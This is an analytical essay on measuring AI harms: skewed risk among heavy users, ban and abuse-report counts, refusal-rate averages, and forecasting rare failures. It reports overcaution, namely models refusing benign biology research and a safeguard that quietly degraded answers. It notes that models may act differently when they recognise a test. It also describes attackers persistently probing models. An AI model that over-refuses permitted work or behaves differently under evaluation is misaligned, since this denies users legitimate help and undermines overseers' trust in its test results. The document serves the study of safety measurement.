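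The top 1% in the invented population send on average 59 times as many messages as everyone else, so the row with 59 times the risk corresponds to an equal risk per message. If each of their messages were twice as risky as other users' messages, their share of the harms would rise from 37% to 54%. The heaviest users' share would be smaller where use is more evenly spread.

The paradox doesn't apply to every disease. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that focusing on high-risk people can be more efficient when many cases arise among them. The table also counts every case equally, even though some may be more severe. In the row with ten times the risk, if each case among the 1,000 heaviest users were ten times as serious as the others, those users would suffer about half of the total harm.

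### What research on misinformation found

Social media researchers have studied the same question with better data on individual users. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of who sees false and extremist content. Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels. The typical user saw very little of either kind of content.

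Budak and colleagues argue that average exposure is therefore a poor measure of danger. They think the risk of real-world harm is greatest in the tails, and that platforms should be accountable for what happens there. They also found that people in the tail often sought out the content. Anthropic describes a similar pattern with Claude, in which users had usually asked for the moral verdicts and ready-made messages that could disempower them.

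But harm can be widespread even when exposure is concentrated. A study of Facebook posts about COVID vaccines compared posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false with misleading posts they hadn't flagged, many of them from mainstream news sources (MIT Sloan, 2024). A flagged post did more to discourage vaccination each time someone saw it, but far more people saw the unflagged ones. According to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, the unflagged posts reduced the intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points per user, 46 times the 0.05-point reduction from flagged posts.

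### Which pattern the AI evidence fits

A small minority of users accounts for much of the emotional engagement with chatbots, as with exposure to misinformation. Phang and colleagues found that total time spent using the chatbot predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor they examined. Severe delusional episodes probably also concentrate among heavy users, because the known cases involve many messages and safeguards can weaken in long conversations. But the evidence doesn't establish how much higher a heavy user's risk is, and distress may be part of the reason people spend more time with chatbots.

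Milder harms could easily follow Rose's pattern. In the Claude data, mild potential for action distortion was about 128 times as common as severe potential. The mild conversations therefore do more damage in total unless a severe conversation does about 128 times as much damage as a mild one. For reality distortion, the threshold is about 22 times as much damage, which a severe delusion could plausibly exceed. The relative damage is unknown, and many of the mild conversations may do no harm.

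The heaviest users are not always the most vulnerable. A programmer who uses Claude all day may be at less risk than someone who has one long conversation during a crisis. Safeguards based only on the amount of use would miss the second person, so the evidence supports paying attention to long personal conversations and signs of crisis as well as total use.

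## What does a misuse rate or a count of banned accounts say about damage?

Some people deliberately use AI systems to harm others, for example by running scams, breaking into computer networks or spreading propaganda. AI companies report this misuse as totals, such as the number of accounts they banned in six months, and in case reports that each describe what one actor did. The totals count every case equally, however much damage it caused. Case reports can describe the damage, but they don't show how common such cases are.

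### Bans without a denominator

Anthropic (2026) reports on its transparency page that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
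| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The page doesn't give the total number of accounts, so readers can't calculate what share Anthropic banned. Even the number of active customers would be a poor denominator if most of the banned accounts were fakes registered in bulk. The number of new accounts would be more useful.

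The page also doesn't break the bans down by reason. In February and August 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. The January 2026 edition adds violations of the terms of service and of the rule against using Claude from unsupported regions. Someone who chats with Claude from an unsupported region can therefore add as much to the total as someone who plans a cyberattack.

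The higher success rate of appeals suggests that wrongful bans have become more common or reviewers more lenient. At least 42,000 of the bans were reversible mistakes. If 11% of all bans were mistaken, that would be about 1.2 million, but the true figure is probably much lower because people who run fake accounts have little reason to appeal.

Anthropic has published one figure with a denominator. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), the company estimated in its stock-market filing that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This share weights customers by how much they spend rather than how much damage they do, so a large reseller in an unsupported country would count for more than a spy with a $20 subscription.

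OpenAI's transparency page does not give a count of banned accounts. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but a network can include any number of accounts. Google (2026) mentioned disabling accounts associated with malicious activity when it announced a threat report in February 2026, but did not say how many.

### Reports of child abuse material

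OpenAI and Anthropic both publish how many reports of child sexual abuse material and related offences they send to NCMEC, the US centre that forwards such reports to law enforcement. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports, and Anthropic gives 15,079. Neither company publishes the number of users or uploads it checked. OpenAI's higher count could come from more users, more uploads or more thorough checks, so it doesn't show that abuse is more common on ChatGPT.

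The unit also matters when counting child exploitation reports. OpenAI says that several reports can concern the same user or piece of content, and that its count includes follow-up reports. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) gives 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content for the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces for the first half of 2025. Reports rose 79-fold, while pieces of content rose 23-fold. Google also publishes the number of reports it sends to NCMEC, but doesn't specify how many involve AI.

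Anthropic's latest figures are more informative because they show how the company found the material. Hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, produced 12,614 of the reports. A classifier that looks for new material produced 2,018, and 193 concerned other offences such as grooming. (These add up to 254 fewer than the total, a difference the page doesn't explain.)

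Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when it used only hash matching. A year later, hash matching alone led to 20 times as many reports, so the new classifier accounts for only a small part of the increase. The rest could come from more uploads, a longer list of known material, wider checks, or the change of unit from pieces of content to reports.

### One espionage campaign among 1.45 million bans

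*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a different kind of misuse, a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The company is highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Claude Code against about thirty targets around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases and stole private data. Over the ten days after it detected the operation, Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

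This campaign barely affects the totals. If the group had used 100 accounts, those accounts would have made up 0.007% of the 1.45 million Anthropic banned in that half-year. With 1,000 accounts, the share would be 0.07%.

The espionage campaign would also be hard to see in traffic figures. At its peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Five requests a second, nonstop for ten days, would total 4.3 million. By comparison, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of secretly training its own models on Claude's answers. Measured by traffic, that one commercial campaign would be about 35 times as large as the espionage campaign.

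The same 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organizations. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the operation to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The targets included government ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The attackers took email from at least eight organizations, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Any bans for this operation, too, would be a tiny fraction of the 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

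Anthropic says its report covers the most notable and novel cases it found, which "aren't typical misuse". Multiplying the damage per case by the number of banned accounts would therefore give a total that is far too high.

### Weighing 10,000 small violations against a grave one

Suppose a company's AI service handles 100 million conversations per quarter. In the first quarter, the company finds 10,000 minor violations, such as spam, and one severe case, such as a break-in at a hospital. In the second quarter, it finds 8,000 minor violations and three severe ones. The company could report these violations as a rate, as a total that weights each case by its harm, or as a table of cases by severity.

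| Way of reporting | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per conversation | 0.0100% | 0.0080% | −20% |
| Weighted total, if a grave case counts as 100 minor ones | 10,100 | 8,300 | −18% |
| Weighted total, if a grave case counts as 10,000 minor ones | 20,000 | 38,000 | +90% |
| Severity table | 10,000 minor, 1 grave | 8,000 minor, 3 grave | Minor cases fell, grave cases rose |

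The misuse rate falls by a fifth even though the number of grave cases triples. The weighted total falls if a grave case counts as fewer than 1,000 minor ones and rises if it counts as more, so whoever picks the weight also decides whether the company appears to be improving.

The severity table doesn't require that choice, so readers can apply their own weights. Someone still has to decide which cases are grave, and the most serious category can hide large differences, since a break-in at one hospital and a break-in at fifty could each count as one case. Adding the number of victims to the table would help. Because the counts are so small, the increase from one grave case to three could also be due to chance.

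Anthropic already has a severity score for cyber misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applies it to 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because the researchers had enough detail about them. The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds three components: the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed, and the observed or potential impact. The researchers add the components instead of multiplying them so that an actor with working malware but no known victim still gets a meaningful score.

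According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the Chinese espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 but used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk actors did, so counting techniques would have made it look much less unusual. But the score doesn't measure damage. The average account scored 46.8, so the campaign would make up about 0.26% of the sum of all 832 scores. A scale that stops at 100 is useful for deciding which actors to investigate first, but it can't represent one case that does a thousand times as much harm as another.

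OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far they spread. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts a campaign that criticized American tariffs and technology policy in Category One, because the posts stayed on one platform and attracted little attention. In October 2026, OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

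The more serious operation did not necessarily gain more from AI. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, and OpenAI mostly didn't see them use it to create campaign content. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the material published by the operators' fake research centre was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Category Five rating describes the whole operation, so counting all of the operation's effects as damage from ChatGPT would be a mistake.

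Even basic facts about damage can be uncertain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) estimates that a romance scam run from Cambodia probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. But the report warns that assessing the impact "requires care", because the main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't verify their claims.

### Why detected misuse is a biased sample

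Companies can only count the misuse they find. Suppose 10,000 clumsy scammers and 20 skilled spy groups use a service, and the company catches half of the scammers but only one in twenty of the groups. It bans 5,000 scammers and one group, so the ban counts make the more serious misuse look ten times rarer, relative to scams, than it is. If the company later gets better at finding spies and catches two groups, espionage appears to have doubled even though only detection has changed.

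Anthropic gives a reason to expect such a gap in its discussion of biological misuse. It argues that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated actors, since more capable ones can hide their intentions behind plausible research. One group it investigated ran a platform for life scientists, many of whom had ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform reached Claude through a service that doesn't retain conversations, and it used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Misuse that moves to a competitor is no less harmful, but Anthropic's figures no longer include it.

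Some harm is also invisible in individual messages. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles and talk to at least 25,000 people through them in two weeks. The roughly 2.36 million messages looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. A misuse rate based on classifying one message at a time could have missed the entire operation.

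Counting banned accounts also introduces bias because accounts don't correspond one-to-one with actors. Anthropic links a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to Alibaba. OpenAI banned a single ChatGPT account whose user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, described an influence effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. In a count of bans, the first case would weigh almost 5,000 times as much as the second.

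The recorded reason for a ban can also be misleading. Anthropic banned two accounts for violating its rules on supported regions, but the accounts were involved in research on toxins, which can be used for medicines or weapons. A breakdown of bans by rule would put them in the same category as ordinary customers in unsupported countries.

The rise from 1.45 million to 11.4 million bans could reflect more misuse, better detection or both. With a fixed number of offending accounts, better detection could explain the whole increase only if Anthropic had previously caught at most 13% of them. But people replace the accounts they lose, so faster enforcement can raise the count even while it reduces misuse. An operator who loses an account once a month adds six bans to a half-year total, and one who loses an account every day adds about 180.

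Severity scores have the same problem. Among the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, the share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more attackers asking for help with operations inside networks the attackers had already entered. The accounts aren't a random sample of attackers, so the increase is stronger evidence of a change in the cases Anthropic could document than of a change among attackers in general.

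### What companies withhold and what they could publish

The companies have good reasons to keep some details private. Guru and colleagues anonymized their data so that nobody could identify the actors. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published some of the operator's web addresses but left out the identities of the app-store publishers, which it shared directly with Apple and Google. Attackers also test safeguards, and a public list of what Anthropic detects would save them some of that work. One AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which ones would make it reveal its reasoning.

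These reasons don't apply to most of the missing denominators. Publishing the total number of new accounts, or the share of bans that came before an account had sent a message, wouldn't help anyone evade detection. Companies could also estimate how many separate operators were behind the bans and publish the number of cases at each level of severity. Guru and colleagues already give the share of their sample in each risk category, along with far more detailed information about what attackers do.

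Publishing very small counts requires more caution. If a company reported no biological misuse in a quarter, anyone who had attempted it then would learn that they had gone undetected. Publishing the figures a year late, or combining several periods, would make them less useful to that person.

A company could repeat the same search at regular intervals to help tell whether a rise in detected misuse comes from more misuse or better detection. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If it ran that search every year with the same methods, any increase would be less likely to come from better detection. The search would still miss researchers who had become better at hiding where they work.

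## What can a refusal rate or a benchmark average say about the worst cases?

Before releasing a model, AI companies send it dangerous requests and measure how often it responds safely. They publish the results in a system card, the safety report issued with the model. Unlike counts of accounts banned for misuse, these results have a clear denominator, because the company knows how many requests it sent. But most are averages, so they don't show whether a model fails occasionally on every kind of request or constantly on a few kinds.

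### How companies produce a harmless-response rate

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, follows the usual method:

1. The company prepares a fixed set of prompts that ask for something harmful. Anthropic's prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages.
2. The model responds to each prompt, once or several times.
3. A grader, often another AI model, decides whether each response helped with the harm.
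4. The share that didn't help is the harmless-response rate.

A second set of prompts covers the same sensitive subjects but contains no harmful requests. The over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the model declines.

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
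| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of harmful prompts through the API, 11 times the rate on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. The site adds safety instructions to every conversation, while the API test used none. An average of the two rates would understate the failure rate through the API and overstate it on claude.ai.

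Failures also vary by subject. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from prompts about illegal drugs. *Section 8*, a summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly 97.84% of the time overall but failed more than 25% of the time on illegal and controlled substances. If the test had 16 equally large areas, this one would account for over 70% of all failures.

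Some of these failures are mild. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the responses about drugs that it marked as harmful in the Fable 5.1 test discouraged drug use but included practical details.

OpenAI's rates depend heavily on whether the prompts come from its standard set or its harder "challenge" set. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which predates Gemini 4, gives changes from the previous model instead of absolute scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's text safety score differs from Gemini 3.0 Pro's by 0.10 percentage points, which could be the difference between 99.8% and 99.9% or between 80.0% and 80.1%.

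Some tests come closer to the worst case. In Anthropic's longer conversations, a simulated user gradually pushes the model towards harm, and a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic reports the results by subject. For cybersecurity, it also uses an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the model and change its approach after being blocked. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. This result is better evidence about persistent attackers than a rate based on single requests.

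### Two models that fail 1% of the time

Suppose a company tests two models on harmful requests, and both give a harmful response 1% of the time. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour being tested. In model A this is 1% for every prompt, while in model B it is 100% for 1% of prompts and zero for the rest.

The chance that a prompt in model A fails at least once in k independent tries is 1 − 0.99^k.

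| Tries per prompt | Model A: prompts that have failed at least once | Model B: prompts that have failed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1% |

The average failure rate per response is 1% in every row.

Model A is more dangerous when users are persistent. Someone who asks the same forbidden question 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer, whatever the question is, and software can easily repeat a question that many times. Asking model B again doesn't change the result, but B immediately answers the 1% of requests it doesn't refuse. If those requests all concern one type of weapon, B's refusals offer no protection against people who want that weapon.

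The models also differ in whom they endanger. Model A gives everyone in distress a bad response about once in every 100 messages. Model B is safe for almost all of them, but it could fail every time for a small group, such as people who describe suicidal thoughts in an unusual way.

Rewording a request can make model B behave more like model A. If B's failing prompts are scattered randomly among wordings of the same request, someone who tries 100 wordings also has a 63% chance of finding one that makes it fail. But if the failing prompts are all about one subject, rewording a request about another subject doesn't help.

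Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each can't distinguish them, because both would fail about 10 times. With ten responses per prompt, both would fail about 100 times, but model A's failures would be spread over about 96 prompts, while model B's would all come from about 10.

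### Easy questions, asked again and again

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used repeated tries like these to test accuracy on easy questions. They wrote 544 prompts that ask a model, for example, to count objects in a picture or follow a simple formatting rule. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times.

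The researchers calculated the chance that four answers picked at random from the six for each prompt would all be correct. A prompt with five correct answers out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83% but scores 33% on this measure, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no mistake. The strictest score requires 16 correct answers, four for each of the four prompts in a family. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest score.

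| Model | One try correct | At least one of four correct | All four correct | All 16 in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Much of the drop occurs because 16 answers give a model 16 chances to make a mistake. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly over all prompts and tries, it would get 16 in a row right 70% of the time. Its actual score is 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on a few prompts.

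GPT-6.2 Astra therefore resembles model B. If its errors were spread evenly across prompts, at least one of four answers would almost always be correct, and all four would be correct 91.5% of the time. In fact, at least one is correct for 97.9% of prompts and all four are correct for 97.5%, so the model gets about 2% of prompts wrong nearly every time, and another try rarely helps. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, is a mixture of A and B. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score comes from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and half from prompts that it got wrong only sometimes.

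Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability, because they get at least one of the 16 answers right in almost every family. This test is lenient because a model that always failed three of the four prompts would pass it. But failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing its variants, which suggests that many of the weaknesses are specific to one picture or wording.

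Different companies' models often share these weaknesses. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt. Together, the 18 models got 78 of 108 answers to that prompt wrong, and only 11 wrong on the other three combined. Someone who switched to another company's model would probably have seen the same mistake.

Errors were also concentrated in certain types of task, with visual perception causing 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strictest score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

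The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test, so the benchmark can't show how often models fail on everyday questions. Human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, but each volunteer tried a prompt only once. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how people would do on the strictest score, or that they are more reliable than models.

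### How biologists disappear from an average

Wrongful refusals can be concentrated too. According to *Section 8*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused only 0.71% of the harmless prompts in Anthropic's own tests. But it refused 33% of the harmless biology prompts in a protein research test from *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026).

They wrote 47 sets of three nearly identical prompts that differ mainly in the protein being studied. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version one from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version one from a more strictly regulated organism or a toxin. Nineteen models answered each prompt five times. Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the test, publishes refusal rates on a leaderboard:

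| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% | 75% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% | 8% |

All these prompts describe legitimate research, but a company may have good reasons to refuse the dual-use ones, so the refusal rate on benign prompts is better evidence of wrongful refusal. The overall rate combines both kinds of prompt, which makes it a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes safe from dangerous work. In the original study, Grok 4.20 was best at refusing dual-use prompts while answering benign ones, but ranked seventh by overall refusals. Counting refusals also misses partial help. Half of the 18 leading models often expressed reservations about dual-use requests but helped anyway.

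A biologist whose question Claude refuses may not get any further by trying again. Weidener and colleagues found that Anthropic's models gave the same kind of safety reason in 99.8% of their refusals, which suggests a fixed filter rather than a fresh judgement each time. Changing the instructions before the question changed the refusal rates of Anthropic's models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other models in the study's comparison.

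Claude Fable 5 had a wider gap between the average and one profession. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal when it released the model in June 2026, but *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched it "with almost all biology queries blocked". Both statements can be true because the over-refusal tests leave out the filters that Anthropic adds in live service. These filters cause the fallbacks to a weaker model, and Anthropic estimated that such fallbacks would affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

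In August, an update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, but this is another average. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research. It defended the broad filter by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Fable 5.2 still has strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, the version with looser safeguards.

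Fallbacks also affect benchmark averages. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis included the weaker model's answers in Fable 5's scores. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one including those answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, but the switch to the weaker model appeared in a separate log rather than in the response.

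Anthropic expected one Fable 5 safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of what they sent. It mainly affected AI researchers. According to Willison (2026), it weakened some answers without notice to the user, and Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers objected.

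Even on simple questions, refusals can be concentrated in a few areas. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, or about 53 times, and all the refusals were in six of the 136 families.

There is less evidence of such gaps between languages. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in seven languages and found minimal differences in harmless responses, but those results can't show how the model behaves in the many languages Anthropic didn't test.

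### What a test without failures can show

A company may also find no failures at all. If each response has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

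p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, a billion similar requests would produce 3 million failures. This is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero.

The 0% over-refusal rate for Fable 5.1 needs the same caution. The card gives a margin of ±0.73% for the model's harmless-response rate on the API. If that is an ordinary 95% interval, it implies about 3,600 independent responses. If the over-refusal test was equally large, the true over-refusal rate could be as high as 0.08%, close to the 0.09% that Anthropic measured for Opus 5.

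In another test, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker against Fable 5.1, this time with the model's safeguards on. The attacker got no useful information for any of 100 harmful requests. By the rule of three, it could still succeed on up to 3% of similar requests.

The rule assumes independent tests. Testing model B with 100 prompts, ten times each, gives 1,000 responses but only 100 independent tests, because each prompt either always fails or never does. The upper bound is then 3% rather than 0.3%, or 30 million failures in a billion requests. Closely related prompts cause a milder version of this problem. In Humanity's First Exam, the correlation between prompts in the same family was 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. By the standard correction for grouped samples, four such prompts provide about as much information as 2.5 to 3.1 independent ones.

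Requests from human attackers are even less independent. The testing company Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests and never got a complete working attack from that model alone. Dividing 3 by 6,500 would not give a meaningful bound, because the testers worked on a limited set of tasks and many of their requests were related.

The rule also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones the model will receive in use. A thousand prompts without any biology provide almost no evidence about how a model treats biologists. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to read the results alongside its findings on whether the model recognized that it was being tested.

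Even when both assumptions hold, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, so some researchers try to forecast rare failures from far fewer tests.

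## Can small tests forecast rare failures?

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss a failure that affects only one prompt in 100,000, but some of the test prompts may come close to causing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use these near misses to predict how a model will behave on far more prompts than they tested. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic.

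A single response shows only whether the model failed that time. If a model fails on one prompt once in 200 tries and on another once in a billion, it will probably pass a test that samples one response to each. The researchers therefore estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response shows the behaviour, and extrapolate from the highest values.

### What the method forecasts

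The method's central quantity is a threshold, Q(n), which is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Q(100) is the 99th percentile and Q(10,000) is the 99.99th. A test of 1,000 prompts can estimate Q(100) directly, but not Q(100,000). Anyone who knows Q(n) for large n can calculate three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts in a deployment. The forecast for it is Q(n).
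- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. If Q(n) equals that level, the frequency is 1/n.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n prompts, each answered once, produces the behaviour. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Q(n) is a typical value for the worst prompt, not an upper limit. Each of the n prompts has a 1/n chance of exceeding it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%.

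### Extreme value theory and the straight line

Jones and colleagues estimate Q(n) beyond the test using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. If the distribution of a sample's maximum, after rescaling, settles into a stable shape as the sample grows, the theory's main theorem limits that shape to three types. The Fréchet type arises from heavy-tailed distributions like the Pareto, the Weibull type from some distributions with an upper limit, and the Gumbel type from many distributions in between, including the bell curve.

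The method assumes the Gumbel type. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the researchers first convert each elicitation probability p into a score that has no upper limit:

ψ = −log(−log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p, from −1.93 at p = 0.001 to −1.53 at 0.01 and 0.37 at 0.5.

In a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of a score below x is exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)). When x is large, the inner exponential is close to zero, and exp(−ε) is nearly 1 − ε for any small ε. The chance S(x) of a score above x is therefore about exp(−(x − μ)/β). Taking logarithms gives

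log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β,

which is a straight line. The researchers write it as log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Let Q_ψ(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S is 1/n at that score, so

log(1/n) = a × Q_ψ(n) + b.

Since log(1/n) is −log n, the forecast is

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper has a minus sign before b in this last formula, but that sign doesn't follow from the line above.) Reversing the conversion gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))). This makes −log Q(n) a power law in n, so every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

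To find a and b, the researchers use ordinary least squares to fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 1,000 prompts reaches the highest of these scores and 1 in 100 reaches the tenth highest.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the scores are of the Gumbel type, or that a finite test reaches far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. Jones and colleagues support the assumption with an analogy to training, in which a language model's error on new text falls as a power law as computing power increases. Picking the worst of n prompts, like training, resembles a search that improves with effort. Experiments have to test whether the line holds for real prompts.

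### From 1,000 prompts to 100,000

Suppose a test shows that the 1-in-100 prompt fails with probability 0.001 and the 1-in-1,000 prompt with probability 0.01. Then −log Q(n) falls from 6.91 to 4.61, so a tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds.

| n | −log Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 | Forecast |
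| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 | Forecast |

If the tenfold rise between the first two rows continued, the probability would be 0.1 for 10,000 prompts and 1, or certain failure, for 100,000. The fitted law rises more slowly and never reaches 1.

The same law gives the other two measures. Q(n) reaches 10% at an n of about 51,000, so a deployment of a million prompts would include about 20 that fail at least a tenth of the time. For aggregate risk, the riskiest 1% of prompts would cause an average of about 0.5 failures per 10,000 prompts. The chance of at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is about 39%, although the worst prompt typically fails only about 5% of the time. With 100,000 prompts, the chance is over 99%. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to fail.

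Small errors in the test can change the forecast considerably. If the 1-in-1,000 prompt had failed with probability 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.04. With a probability of 0.02, it would be 0.29. Fitting ten points reduces the effect of an error in any one of them, but a test set may still happen to contain unusually risky or safe prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

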